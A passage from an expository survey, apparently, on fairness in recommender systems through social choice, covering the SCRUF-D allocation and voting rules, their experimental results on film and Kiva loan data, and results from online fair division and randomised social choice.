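The first phase, allocation, decides which stakeholder agents may act on the arriving user's list. Each agent i supplies its need, 1 − m(i), where m(i) is its fairness score, and its compatibility with the user, c(i). The allocation rule turns these numbers into non-negative weights that add up to 1. The operator can use the weights as probabilities in a lottery that picks one agent to act, or let every agent act with its own weight.

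In the second phase, choice, the selected agents vote with the recommender on the order of the items. The recommender always votes, with a weight λ that the operator sets. The system then adds the finished list to the history, and the agents update their scores before the next user arrives.

Burke and colleagues follow three arrivals. H, A and L all start with a score of 0.5, and H wins the first draw. The resulting list contains a health loan and a large loan but no African one, so H and L now score 1 and A drops to 0.25. A's need gives it a high chance with the second user, and it wins. When the third user arrives every agent scores 1, so none of them acts and the user gets the recommender's own list. (Real scores would move more slowly, since they average over many lists.)

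### Three rules for one user

Aird and colleagues test three allocation rules. Worst-off first is the rule from the 2020 experiment that goes by need alone. The lottery draws one agent with probability

p(i) = (1 − m(i)) × c(i) / the sum of (1 − m(j)) × c(j) over all agents j.

The third rule lets all agents act at once and uses the same numbers as voting weights.

| Agent | Need | Compatibility | Need × compatibility | Worst-off first | Lottery chance, or weight |
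|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.625 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.234 |
| L | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.141 |

The worst-off-first rule assigns this lender to A, although they have shown little openness to African loans. The lottery favours H, which ranks second on both need and compatibility. L is the most compatible but has almost reached its target, so it rarely wins.

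The product of need and compatibility combines two ideas of fairness. Aird and colleagues use Moulin's list of four grounds for giving someone a resource, which include compensation for a disadvantage and fitness to use the resource well. Need is close to compensation and compatibility to fitness. Under Broome's theory, only need would count as a claim, so an agent's chance would not depend on how receptive the user is.

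### What squaring does

The 2023 workshop paper *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* squares compatibility in the formula. Arithmetically, this increases compatibility's influence, although a footnote says the exponent reduces it. The three-agent follow-up, *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024), also describes squaring as a discount.

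| Exponent on compatibility | H | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (need only) | 0.370 | 0.556 | 0.074 |
| 1/2 | 0.510 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.070 | 0.188 |

With an exponent of 2, L overtakes A, although A's need is seven and a half times as large. The ratio of two agents' chances is the ratio of their needs times the ratio of their compatibilities raised to the exponent. H is four times as compatible as A, so squaring increases that factor from 4 to 16. The mistake probably arises because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, but the formula divides by the total, so only ratios matter. An operator who wants to discount compatibility needs an exponent below 1. The same footnote adds that the exponent can be adjusted to favour accuracy over fairness, which is right if adjusting means raising it.

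### The same average, but different lists

The lottery and the weights use identical numbers, so Aird and colleagues expected the two to agree on average. The two differed in their experiments because a list is a ranking cut off after a few places, and cutting off a ranking is not a linear operation.

Suppose the recommender contributes 75% of the score for the six loans in the Kiva example and the agents contribute 25%, with chances of 0.625, 0.234 and 0.141. The Central American health loan has an average score of 0.381 whether these chances are used as weights or in a lottery. With weights, it is third in every list, behind the two clothing loans at 0.450 and 0.410, and the better of the two African loans scores 0.215 and never appears. With the lottery, the health loan comes first when H wins, which is 62.5% of the time, and an African loan appears when A or L wins, the other 37.5%.

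The gap widens under voting rules that look only at rankings. Aird and colleagues compare four ways to combine the votes:

- Rescoring adds a bonus to the protected items' scores, as in the example.
- Borda converts each voter's ranking into points and adds them up.
- Copeland compares every pair of items by weighted majority and orders items by their wins.
- Ranked Pairs also uses pairwise majorities but gives precedence to the largest ones.

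Suppose λ is 0.7 and the agents' weights add up to 1. If H wins the lottery, it votes with weight 1 and beats the recommender in every comparison between a health loan and another loan. If all agents vote, H has only 0.625 and loses to the recommender's 0.7 unless A or L sides with it. The workshop paper found that agents voting together were mostly outvoted in this way. The lottery gives the operator the opposite problem, because the drawn agent wins at every λ below 1 and changing λ within that range has no effect. On the film data, Aird and colleagues found the same outcome for all such settings.

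### Results on films

The film experiment used two agents and about a million ratings from 6,040 users. One agent aimed to give 28% of recommended places to films not in English, and the other aimed to give 12% to films by women writers and directors. A score of 1 means the lists reached the target.

Aird and colleagues combine the two scores with a norm, (√m₁ + √m₂)² / 4, which, for a given total, is lower the more unequal the scores are. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, while scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.45. For each combination of rules, they chose the λ with the highest norm among settings that lost at most 5% of accuracy. The last column of the table is recalculated from their scores, with anything above 1 counted as 1.

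| Allocation | Voting | Accuracy (nDCG) | Not in English | By women | Norm | Norm, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reordering | | 0.0331 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Worst-off first | Rescoring | 0.0321 | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.669 | 0.610 |
| Lottery | Rescoring | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.643 | 0.605 |
| Weights | Rescoring | 0.0318 | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.730 | 0.636 |
| Worst-off first | Ranked Pairs | 0.0314 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.746 | 0.664 |
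| Lottery | Ranked Pairs | 0.0298 | 1.24 | 0.36 | 0.735 | 0.639 |
| Weights | Ranked Pairs | 0.0316 | 1.19 | 0.39 | 0.737 | 0.663 |

The lottery with rescoring reduced accuracy the least, by about 1%. The lottery with Ranked Pairs reduced it by 10% and could not meet the 5% limit at any setting. No combination gave films by women more than 0.40 of their 12% target, or just under 5% of places.

Under the published norm, an agent that has passed its target can keep raising the total even if the other agent gains nothing, which is odd for a measure meant to penalise inequality. Capping the scores removes this bonus, and the ranking of the rules then depends on how well they serve films by women. By that standard, Ranked Pairs does best with either worst-off first or weights.

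The two older methods in the comparison did worse. OFair, which treats each protected feature as a kind of diversity to add to every list, lost 21% of accuracy, with a norm of 0.51. Multi-FR, which optimises all users' lists together in advance, overshot both targets and lost 77% of accuracy.

### Results on loans

The loan experiment used the same Kiva data as the 2020 study. One agent promoted large loans, about 4% of the total, with a target of 20%. The other promoted loans to the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates, with a target of 30%. In the published results, the row for lists without reordering has its last two columns swapped, showing 0.348 as the norm and 0.255 as the average, the reverse of what the formula gives. The Multi-FR rows for both datasets contain the same error, which the next table corrects.

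| Allocation | Voting | Accuracy (nDCG) | The two agents' scores | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reordering | | 0.0074 | 0.66 and 0.04 | 0.255 |
| OFair | | 0.0080 | 0.66 and 0.45 | 0.553 |
| Multi-FR | | 0.0262 | 0.45 and 0.62 | 0.530 |
| Worst-off first | All four | 0.0080 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 1.003 |
| Lottery | All four | 0.0088 to 0.0089 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Weights | Copeland or Ranked Pairs | 0.0090 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.997 |
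| Weights | Borda | 0.0082 | 0.65 and 0.51 | 0.578 |

Almost every combination reached both targets and also improved accuracy, by 22% in the best case. This looks too good, probably because of the recommender. Its accuracy was only 0.0074, compared with 0.057 in the 2020 study, and details of measurement can't explain a gap that wide. Aird and colleagues chose a method that tends to suggest whatever is popular, so almost any change could help. The voting rules often gave identical results, which suggests to the researchers that each list held only a few protected loans to move. Multi-FR was about three times as accurate as any SCRUF-D version, probably because it learns its own recommendations instead of reordering weak ones.

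The ranking of the allocation rules isn't stable either. The lottery was more accurate than worst-off first on this data, but in the workshop paper, which used the same lenders but squared compatibility and set different targets, the lottery with rescoring was less accurate than worst-off first. Most lenders who were receptive to one agent's loans were also receptive to the other's. When compatibilities are equal, they cancel out of the formula and the lottery depends only on need, so the Kiva data is a very weak test of the effect of compatibility.

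### Regret over time

For that reason Aird and colleagues generated 1,500 artificial users. The first 500 were receptive to agent 2, the next 500 to agent 1 and the last 500 to neither in particular. For each agent they tracked cumulative regret, the sum of its need over all arrivals so far. An agent that stays at a score of 0.8 for a hundred users accumulates a regret of 20 over those users.

All three rules cut regret to at most a tenth of its level without reordering, while OFair helped much less. The weights did slightly better than the lottery for agent 2. Worst-off first had the lowest regret for both agents but lost the most accuracy, though the differences in accuracy were small. Aird and colleagues conclude that rules that respond to current needs produce much fairer results than fixed ones. The experiment supports this for sharply segmented arrivals, which were designed to require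 such a response.

All these experiments have two agents with the same kind of fairness score. The follow-up by Aird, Štefancová and colleagues tests three agents, each with a different metric, on both the film and the loan data. It reports that the system can serve all three together. This is closer to the situation at Kiva, which will probably need five to ten agents according to the workshop paper.

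### Starvation

If an agent's score is slow to improve, worst-off first keeps selecting it and the other agents get no turns, a problem the workshop paper calls starvation. In these experiments, agents can only reorder items that the recommender has returned. If few of those are African loans, A's need may stay at 0.75 however often it acts, and H, whose need is now 0.5, gets no turns until its own need passes 0.75.

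The workshop paper reports a mild form of this. The first artificial users were a poor match for the agent with the harder target, but worst-off first kept selecting that agent anyway, so the other agent missed many of the users who would have welcomed its items. The weights selected the other agent for more of these users. By the end, worst-off first was still fairer, but it was substantially less accurate.

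The workshop paper says the lottery protects against starvation because every agent with some need and some compatibility has a chance. This protection can be weak. Suppose one agent has a need of 1 and a compatibility of 0.05, and another has a need of 0.1 and a compatibility of 0.9. The first has received nothing, yet it wins only 36% of the time, and only 3% if compatibility is squared. Need can't rise above 1, so an agent that has gone without for ten thousand lists has no higher need than one that has gone without for a hundred.

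### Comparing needs

All three rules compare one agent's need with another's. Aird and colleagues argue that this assumes less than the common practice of trading fairness off against revenue or utility, because it compares fairness only with fairness. However, putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make the scores mean the same thing.

A's score in the Kiva example is the fraction of lists with at least one African loan. Suppose ten lists of ten loans contain three African loans in total. A scores 0.3 if they are in three different lists and 0.1 if they are all in one list. An agent whose score was the share of places held by African loans, divided by a 30% target, would score 0.1 either way.

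Targets matter just as much. The workshop paper set a target of 30% for large loans and 20% for underfunded countries, while Aird and colleagues later used 20% for large loans and 30% for underfunded countries. If a tenth of recommended loans are large, the agent for large loans has a need of 0.67 with the 30% target and 0.50 with the 20% target. Anyone who can raise an agent's target can therefore raise its chance of selection. An operator who sets eating speeds by need in the probabilistic serial mechanism faces the same problem.

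### Who bears the cost

Reordering usually makes a list less useful to its reader. In *Who Pays?*, Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) define a user's cost of fairness as the utility of the recommender's own list minus the utility of the reordered one. They assume that designers fix the total cost over all users. If the system mainly reorders lists for receptive users, those users bear more of that total and people with narrow tastes bear little.

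Users may therefore gain by appearing to have narrow interests. Suppose a lender's list is worth 1 without reordering and 0.9 with it. By funding only one kind of loan for a while, the lender avoids the reordering but gets duller recommendations, worth 0.96. The lender gains 0.06, and other users bear the 0.1 loss that the lender avoided. Farastu and colleagues call this ε-bossiness. A person is bossy in the standard sense if they can change what others get without changing what they get themselves. That can't happen here, because a false history also changes the lender's own list, so they extend the idea to people who accept a small loss to escape a larger one. They concede that the total loss may not be fixed. If no other user bears the avoided loss, the borrowers lose instead, because the system promotes fewer of their loans.

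SCRUF-D's lottery limits this escape because it divides by the total. Compatibilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.09 give the same chances as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, so a lender who is only slightly receptive to everything faces as many reorderings as an open-minded one. Only a lender whose compatibility with every agent is zero escapes completely. The chances therefore change abruptly when one compatibility rises above zero. If a single large loan is the only variety in a lender's history, only L has a positive compatibility, and L wins every draw in which it has any need.

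An operator could soften the jump by adding an entry for "nobody" with a fixed weight, such as 0.2. Some agent would then act 76% of the time for the lender in the first table and 24% of the time for a lender with a tenth of those compatibilities. This is gentler on reluctant lenders but restores the reward for appearing narrow.

Farastu and colleagues consider other remedies. Requiring a minimum number of protected items in every list makes everyone contribute, but users may learn to ignore those items. Capping each user's loss limits the burden on tolerant users, but the methods Farastu and colleagues cite for this compute all lists in one batch. The workshop paper suggests adding an agent for the users, which would track how unevenly the changes to their lists are spread.

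### Guarantees that are missing

Aird and colleagues leave open which fair-division guarantees their architecture could offer. We can check a few of them for the lottery using the invented scores for u1, u2 and u3. If the three agents have equal needs, the lottery gives these shares.

| Agent | u1 | u2 | u3 | Expected number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.474 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.94 |
| A | 0.368 | 0.077 | 0.769 | 1.21 |
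| L | 0.158 | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

The lottery in the table is inefficient. A prefers u3 to u2 and L prefers the reverse, so both would gain if A traded its 0.077 chance of u2 for L's 0.077 chance of u3. The lottery gives every agent with some need and compatibility a chance at every user, so any two such agents that rank two users in opposite orders could make a similar trade. H and L also get less than one user each on average, so the lottery doesn't guarantee an equal split.

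No agent envies another at these scores, but that depends on the scale of the scores. If L's formula produced numbers a tenth as large, L's ranking would be the same, but its expected number of users would fall to 0.16. H would then have a higher chance than L of getting each user, so L would envy H whatever L's utilities were. The probabilistic serial mechanism would still give the same shares.

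Feedback from past lists takes the place of these guarantees. When an agent gets too few users, it falls behind its target, so its need rises and it wins more often. This can partly correct a bad scale, but only until need reaches 1.

The worst-off-first rule ignores the scale of compatibility and guarantees an agent attention only when it is furthest behind. The weights divide influence among agents instead of users, and under majority voting an agent's influence may have no effect.

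### Later use

The group has kept extending the system. In *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice*, Aird, Stefancova and colleagues (2025) add fairness to individual providers and find that it goes together with fairness to some groups and conflicts with fairness to others. In *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) restate the group's case against using envy as a fairness test for personalised systems, so the group is less likely to adopt envy-free allocation rules.

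Outside the group, Cissé and Mouhoub (2026) call SCRUF-D their most direct conceptual competitor in *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*. Their own method merges users with similar ratings and rejects any merger that would reduce fairness or variety by more than a set amount. They borrow a fairness metric from the three-agent follow-up but don't run SCRUF-D as a baseline, because they would have to design and calibrate its agents and voting rules separately for each of their four datasets. They call this comparison a priority for future work.

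An operator would also have to do that calibration. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 blog post about a podcast interview with Burke, describes moving from simulations to large production systems as the harder test. It also cautions that these agents are formal representations of fairness concerns and have little to do with the large language model agents that now share the name.

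## When opportunities arrive one at a time

SCRUF-D has to choose an agent for each user without knowing who will arrive next. Researchers study this kind of problem as online fair division, in which indivisible objects arrive one by one and a rule must give each to an agent immediately and permanently. Researchers usually assume that an agent cares only about the objects it receives.

### The food bank problem

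For *Online Fair Division* (2015), Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues worked with Food Bank Australia, which passes donated food on to charities. Donations come in throughout the day, and staff must start handing them out before they know what else will arrive. In a recommender system, the stakeholder agents correspond to the charities, and each arriving user corresponds to a donation. Aird and colleagues make a similar comparison, but point out that recommending a loan doesn't use it up, so the scarce resource is the user's visit.

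In the simplest model, agents only declare whether they want an object. A stakeholder agent could want every user whose compatibility is above a cut-off, such as 0.2. Aleksandrov and colleagues analyse two rules:

- Like draws with equal chances among the agents that want the object.
- Balanced Like draws with equal chances among those of them that have received the fewest objects so far.

The probabilistic serial mechanism becomes the Like rule when the operator runs it on one user at a time and lets agents refuse users. The next table shows both rules over six arrivals.

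| Arrival | Wanted by | Under Like | Under Balanced Like | Balanced Like's totals for H, A, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, A | 1/2 each | Coin toss | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | H, A | 1/2 each | The agent that lost the toss | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | H | H | H | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | A, L | 1/2 each | L | 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | L | L | L | 2, 1, 2 |
| 6 | H, A, L | 1/3 each | A | 2, 2, 2 |

Balanced Like always gives each agent two users. Under Like, H gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.33 users on average, and A and L get 1.83 each. A gets no users if it loses all four of its draws, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/12.

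The outcome of Balanced Like, however, depends on the order of arrival. If the same six users arrive in reverse, it gives each agent two users only half the time. Otherwise L gets one user, one of H and A gets two, and the other gets three. Under Like, an agent's expected total is the same for any order of arrival.

### What the two rules guarantee

The Like mechanism is strategy-proof. An agent that falsely claims to want a user can only win a user it has no use for, and an agent that falsely refuses one gives up a chance without improving any later chance. Aleksandrov and colleagues remark in passing that Like is not strategy-proof when values differ in size, which contradicts their own theorem. The theorem is right as long as an agent's value for several users is the sum of its values for each.

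Balanced Like is not strategy-proof, because winning a user now lowers an agent's priority later. Suppose three users arrive in turn. Agent H wants all three, agent A wants the first and third, and agent L wants only the second. If all three agents are honest, H wins 9/8 users on average. If H pretends not to want the first user, A gets that user and H keeps its priority for the other two. H's average then rises to 5/4, while L's falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

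To plan this, H has to know which users will arrive. Aleksandrov and colleagues point out that a cautious agent will take a user it wants now if later ones might be worthless to it. Under Balanced Like with two agents and yes-or-no preferences, an agent always does best by reporting honestly. But if L values the first user at 1/4 and the second at 3/4, and the other agent wants both, L can gain by refusing the first.

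| Property | Like | Balanced Like |
|---|---|---|
| No agent gains from a false report | Yes | Only with two agents and yes-or-no preferences |
| No envy before the draw | Yes | With yes-or-no preferences |
| Limited envy after the draw | No, even with two agents and yes-or-no preferences | At most one user, with yes-or-no preferences |

Like's weakness is that one agent can win every lottery by luck. Balanced Like prevents long losing streaks. An agent with no users can lose only to another agent with none, so with three agents, each is guaranteed at least one of the first three users it wants.

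When values differ in size, Balanced Like can be worse than Like. Suppose only L wants the first user, with a compatibility of 0.1, and both A and L want the second, whom L scores at 0.9. L gets the first user, so Balanced Like gives the second to A, which has fewer users. L ends up with 0.1 and is certain to envy A. Under Like, L would also have had an even chance of getting the second user.

For this reason, Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest using Balanced Like only if the food bank can pack items into parcels of similar value, and using Like otherwise. An operator can't repackage users, but it could keep separate counts for users of high and low compatibility.

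### How slowly envy can grow

In *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) let an agent's value for a user be any number between 0 and 1. They measure envy after T arrivals as the largest amount by which any agent values another's users above its own. Some envy is unavoidable, so they ask whether envy per arrival can shrink to zero as T grows.

Giving each user to an agent chosen uniformly at random achieves this. Suppose three agents value every user at 1. At each arrival, H's envy of L rises by 1 with probability 1/3, falls by 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays the same. After T arrivals, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √(2T/3), which is 20 for 600 users and only ten times that for 60,000. Benade and colleagues prove that with n agents, expected envy grows no faster than √(T log T / n), whatever the values are.

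Giving each new user to the most envious agent can do much worse than choosing an agent at random, even though random choice ignores everything that has happened so far. Suppose H and L already envy each other a little, and every new user is nearly worthless to the more envious agent but worth 1 to the other. The more envious agent gets the user and gains almost nothing, while the other agent's envy rises by 1. The other agent is now the more envious one, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 arrivals, the largest envy is about 500.

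No rule can do much better than random choice against an adversary that sees each decision before picking the next user. When H and L have received equally many users, the adversary picks one worth 1 to each. When H is ahead, it picks users worth 1 to H but less to L, for example 0.87 if H leads by one and 0.82 if H leads by two. It does the reverse when L is ahead. If a rule gives one user to H and the next to L, they have equally many users again, but L has missed a user worth 1 and received one worth only 0.87.

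L loses less from such exchanges when H's lead is larger, but building up the lead also makes L envious. The best compromise is a lead of roughly √T, and by then L's envy has grown almost as fast as √T.

Benade and colleagues also give a deterministic rule that matches random choice. It assigns each pair of agents a penalty that rises exponentially with the envy between them, and gives each user to the agent that keeps the total penalty lowest.

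An adversary that reacts to every decision is an extreme assumption. In *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025) worked out how envy grows under weaker assumptions.

| How the users' values arise | Lowest achievable growth of envy | For a million users, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary reacts to each decision | √T | 1,000 |
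| An adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance | √(log T) | 4 |
| Every agent's value for every user is an independent draw from one distribution | No growth | Constant |

The last case fits stakeholder agents badly, because the same lenders are often receptive to several agents' loans. The second seems closer, since lenders mostly visit for their own reasons. But recommendations influence which loans lenders fund, which changes the lenders' compatibility scores on their next visit. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge note in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) that an adaptive adversary is a better model for such feedback loops.

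Waiting for a batch also helps limit envy. If users arrive in batches of m, Benade and colleagues can keep envy to about √(T/m), so making batches four times as large halves the bound. In each batch, they start from envy-free shares and round them so that little envy remains. The probabilistic serial mechanism with Aziz's draw does both.

### Agents with few users

An envy of 200 is small for an agent with 20,000 users but large for one with 50. Envy-freeness up to one object is a better test for small numbers, but it is very hard to meet online. Wang and Wei (2025) show this with three arrivals in *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond*. Their example, rescaled to compatibility scores, goes as follows.

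1. The first user is worth 0.1 to both H and L. Suppose H gets it.
2. The second is worth 1 to H and 0.01 to L. If H gets it too and nobody else arrives, L has nothing, and H still has a user L wants after losing one. So L must get it.
3. The third is worth 1 to both. If H gets it, L has 0.01 against the 0.1 that remains after removing H's best user. If L gets it, H has 0.1 against the 1 that remains after removing one of L's.

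Either way, one agent has only a tenth of what the test requires. More extreme values can make this fraction arbitrarily small, so no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed fraction.

A lottery doesn't solve the problem, even if the sequence of opportunities is fixed in advance. Chen and Long (*Randomized Online Fair Division*, 2026) prove that for any lottery and any fraction, some sequence keeps the chance of reaching that fraction to at most (n + 1)/(2n), which is 2/3 for three agents. Cohen and colleagues show that this chance falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

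The Like mechanism does satisfy a looser test. Cohen and colleagues' bound implies that with three agents and a fixed sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every agent values its own users at 90% or more of any other agent's users, once the other agent's 96 best users are removed. The number 96 doesn't depend on how many users arrive, so removing that many matters little for an operator with 60,000 users but makes the guarantee almost meaningless for one with 100.

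A rule that takes past outcomes into account can protect unlucky agents. In Cohen and colleagues' Deficit Allocation, whenever q agents want a user, each of those agents' deficits rises by 1/q. When an agent wins, its deficit falls by 6, but never below zero. An agent with a deficit of 5 is about three times as likely to win as one with no deficit, and an agent with a deficit of 10 about 270 times as likely. Each agent has a separate deficit for each range of values, so winning several low-value users doesn't make up for missing a high-value one. Unlike SCRUF-D's need score, a deficit has no upper limit.

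Deficit Allocation can give an agent less than an equal share in expectation. Chen and Long avoid this with a rule that offers each user to the agents in a fixed order and makes each agent accept exactly one in every k similarly valued users it considers. The rule is envy-free before the draw. When there are many agents, it also very probably gives each at least 38% of its equal share, counting the best user the agent missed. This result settles whether any rule could secure a constant fraction on average, which Cohen and colleagues had left open, but it adds little when there are only three agents.

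### Planning with a forecast

Operators usually know something about who will come, so they can run the probabilistic serial mechanism on a forecast. This is one way to adapt the mechanism to online division, which Aleksandrov and colleagues left to future work. Suppose the operator expects 100 lenders each of types u1, u2 and u3 next week. Running the mechanism on these supplies gives the same shares as before, so when a u2 lender arrives, L acts with probability 3/4 and H with probability 1/4. The lender doesn't have to wait for a batch.

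The operator can reduce the role of luck by drawing from a shuffled deck of cards. For every four u2 lenders, the deck has three cards for L and one for H, so H gets exactly 25 of the 100 u2 lenders. If the forecast is right, the plan is envy-free in expectation and ordinally efficient. Like would instead give each agent a third of every type if all the agents wanted every type.

Suppose only 50 u1 lenders and 150 u3 lenders arrive. The plan still gives H 25 u2 lenders and L 75. H has 50 lenders of its two best types and L has 75, so H may envy L. With a correct forecast, H would have eaten 37.5 of the u2 lenders, and each agent would have had 62.5 lenders of those two types. The operator can limit such errors by updating the forecast and rerunning the mechanism every day.

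Forecasts matter most when one agent has few suitable users. In an example based on one from Aleksandrov and colleagues, agents H, A and L all want the first three users, but only A and L want the next six. Balanced Like gives each agent one of the first three and splits the rest between A and L, so H gets one user and A and L get four each. Like gives the same totals on average. If the rule saved the first three users for H, each agent could have three.

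Limiting every agent to three users doesn't achieve this. Each agent still gets one of the first three, A and L then take two more each, and the last two users go to nobody. The rule has to account for the scarcity of H's users. The probabilistic serial mechanism, run on a forecast of all nine users with Katta and Sethuraman's treatment of ties, reserves the first three for H. But if the other six never come, A and L get nothing.

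### What different forecasts can guarantee

*Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (Neoh, Peters and Teh, 2025) compares two kinds of forecast. One gives each agent's total value for all the users to come. The other lists the values each agent will assign, but not their order or which values of different agents belong to the same user. *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) supplies the remaining results for three or more agents. The table shows what a deterministic rule can guarantee when an adversary chooses the order in which users arrive.

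| Forecast | An equal share of total value, after adding one missed user | Envy-freeness up to one object |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No positive fraction |
| Each agent's total value | Yes | Fully for two agents, no positive fraction for three or more |
| Each agent's list of values | Yes | Fully for two agents, at least 1/2 for three and 0.38 for four, no positive fraction for five or more |

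With the five to ten agents likely at Kiva, even a perfect list of values would not be enough for this test.

The method behind most of the results for lists turns the forecast into a picking order. Suppose H expects values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and L expects 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The operator assumes that both agents rank the users identically and fixes the order H, L, L, H. Under that assumption, H would get 0.9 + 0.1 and L would get 0.6 + 0.4, for a total of 1.0 each.

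The first real user is worth 0.5 to H and 0.8 to L. The operator simulates the picking order on this user and three imaginary ones with the remaining values. H picks first and takes the imaginary user worth 0.9. L picks next and takes the real user, so the operator gives L that user and removes that turn from the order. The second real user is worth 0.1 to H and 0.6 to L, and the same simulation also gives it to L. The last two users go to H. H ends up with a total value of 1.2 and L with 1.4. Neoh and colleagues prove that no agent gets less than in the imagined case.

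Seeing a few arrivals ahead can also help. *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* (2025) studies the case where each agent assigns only two different values to the objects. With three agents, a rule that can see the next two arrivals guarantees envy-freeness up to two objects after every arrival and up to one object after every third. Most of the other guarantees apply only after the last arrival.

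Forecasts that are too high do more harm than forecasts that are too low. Neoh and Teh study rules that meet a certain fairness standard whenever the forecast is exact. Under this standard, for each agent there must be some way to divide the other users among the other agents that leaves it without envy up to any object. If the true values are up to 5% higher than forecast, then with three agents about 10% of the guarantee is lost. If they are up to 5% lower, the loss is about 20%, and it grows with the number of agents. Forecasts that are too high by a factor of 1.5 can destroy the guarantee, while forecasts that are too low always leave some of it. An operator that is unsure how many good users will come should therefore lean towards the lower estimate.

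## When agents care about each other's decisions

The guarantees so far assume that an agent benefits only from the users it gets. That assumption is reasonable for apartments and school seats, but one stakeholder agent's decision can also help or harm another. In the Kiva example of Aird and colleagues, when H acts for the first lender, the list also satisfies L because it still includes a loan above $5,000 that the recommender had ranked second.

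We can check the other possible lists in the same way. H is satisfied if health loans make up a third of the list, the same as their share of the six available loans. One African loan is enough for A, and one large loan is enough for L.

| Who holds the decision right | H satisfied | A satisfied | L satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Half the time | No | Yes |
| H | Yes | No | Yes |
| A | Half the time | Yes | Yes |
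| L | No | Yes | Yes |

("Half the time" means that two loans tie for third place and only one of them is a health loan.)

L is satisfied whoever acts, so it gains nothing from being selected for this lender. H does worse when L acts than when A or nobody acts. If H has a 1/3 chance of holding the right, its chance of being satisfied is 2/3 when A has the remaining probability and 1/3 when L has it. H's own row of shares is the same in both cases, so a test that compares rows, such as envy-freeness in expectation, cannot detect the difference.

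A list of the two clothing loans and the African health loan could satisfy all three agents, but it appears only if A acts and wins the tie-break. Aird and colleagues expect fairness goals to overlap like this, for instance when promoting a neglected region also promotes a neglected sector, and they suggest tracking each agent's effect on all the goals.

### Lotteries over shared outcomes

In randomised social choice, all agents rank the same outcomes, possibly with ties, and a rule turns their rankings into a lottery over those outcomes. Assigning objects is a special case in which each outcome is a complete assignment and an agent is indifferent between any two assignments that give it the same object.

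The simplest such rule is random dictatorship, which draws an agent at random and imposes its favourite outcome. Aziz's *Maximal Recursive Rule* cites Gibbard's 1977 result that, if all rankings are strict, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that are efficient after the draw. But stakeholder agents often rank outcomes equally, and random dictatorship doesn't specify which of the drawn agent's tied favourites to impose.

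This choice can double an agent's chance of being satisfied. Suppose that for some user H accepts lists h and m, A accepts a and m, and L accepts only l. If the drawn agent imposes its own list (h, a or l), each agent is satisfied with probability 1/3. If H and A each choose m when drawn, their probabilities rise to 2/3 and L's stays at 1/3. The first lottery is wasteful whenever it draws H or A, which happens two thirds of the time, because m would satisfy both of them and leave L no worse off.

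### Probabilistic serial for shared outcomes

In *A Generalization of Probabilistic Serial to Randomized Social Choice*, Aziz and Stursberg (2014) extend the eating procedure to outcomes that agents share. They call their rule egalitarian simultaneous reservation and describe it in terms of towers.

1. Sort each agent's outcomes into classes of equally good ones. Each class is a tower with a ceiling, which starts at height 0. The height of the ceiling is the minimum probability that the final lottery must give to that class.
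2. Every agent starts on the floor of the tower for its best class and climbs at speed 1. When it reaches the ceiling, it pushes the ceiling up as it climbs. Two agents pushing the same ceiling move it no faster than one.
3. A ceiling freezes when no lottery could meet a higher minimum along with all the other minimums. The agent under it drops to the floor of the tower for its next class and starts climbing again.
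4. When all the ceilings have frozen, choose any lottery that meets every minimum. If there are several, every agent is indifferent between them.

In the example, H raises the minimum combined probability of h and m, A does the same for a and m, and L for l alone. At time t, each minimum is t. Putting probability t on m meets the first two minimums and putting t on l meets the third, so the lottery needs 2t in total. That total reaches 1 at time 1/2, when all three minimums stop rising. The resulting lottery puts 1/2 on m and 1/2 on l, which satisfies each agent half the time.

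An agent can lose influence because each tower starts from the floor. In a five-agent example from Aziz and Stursberg, all the first ceilings freeze at time 1/3. By then the lottery must give 1/3 to outcome a, 1/3 to c, and 1/3 to b and d together. Agent 1 moves to b and pushes up its minimum probability. Agent 2 prefers d to b but ranks c above both, and c is already guaranteed 1/3. Agent 2 therefore spends the next third of the time climbing to a ceiling without raising it, and by then b has the whole remaining third of the probability.

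If the outcomes are complete assignments, pushing up a ceiling is the same as eating, and a ceiling freezes when the objects it covers run out. Aziz and Stursberg prove that their rule then always gives the probabilistic serial shares or, if there are ties, the shares from Katta and Sethuraman's extension. Bogomolnaia's leximin definition also carries over, since *The most ordinally egalitarian of random voting rules* shows that the rule is the only one that is leximin-best in the same sense.

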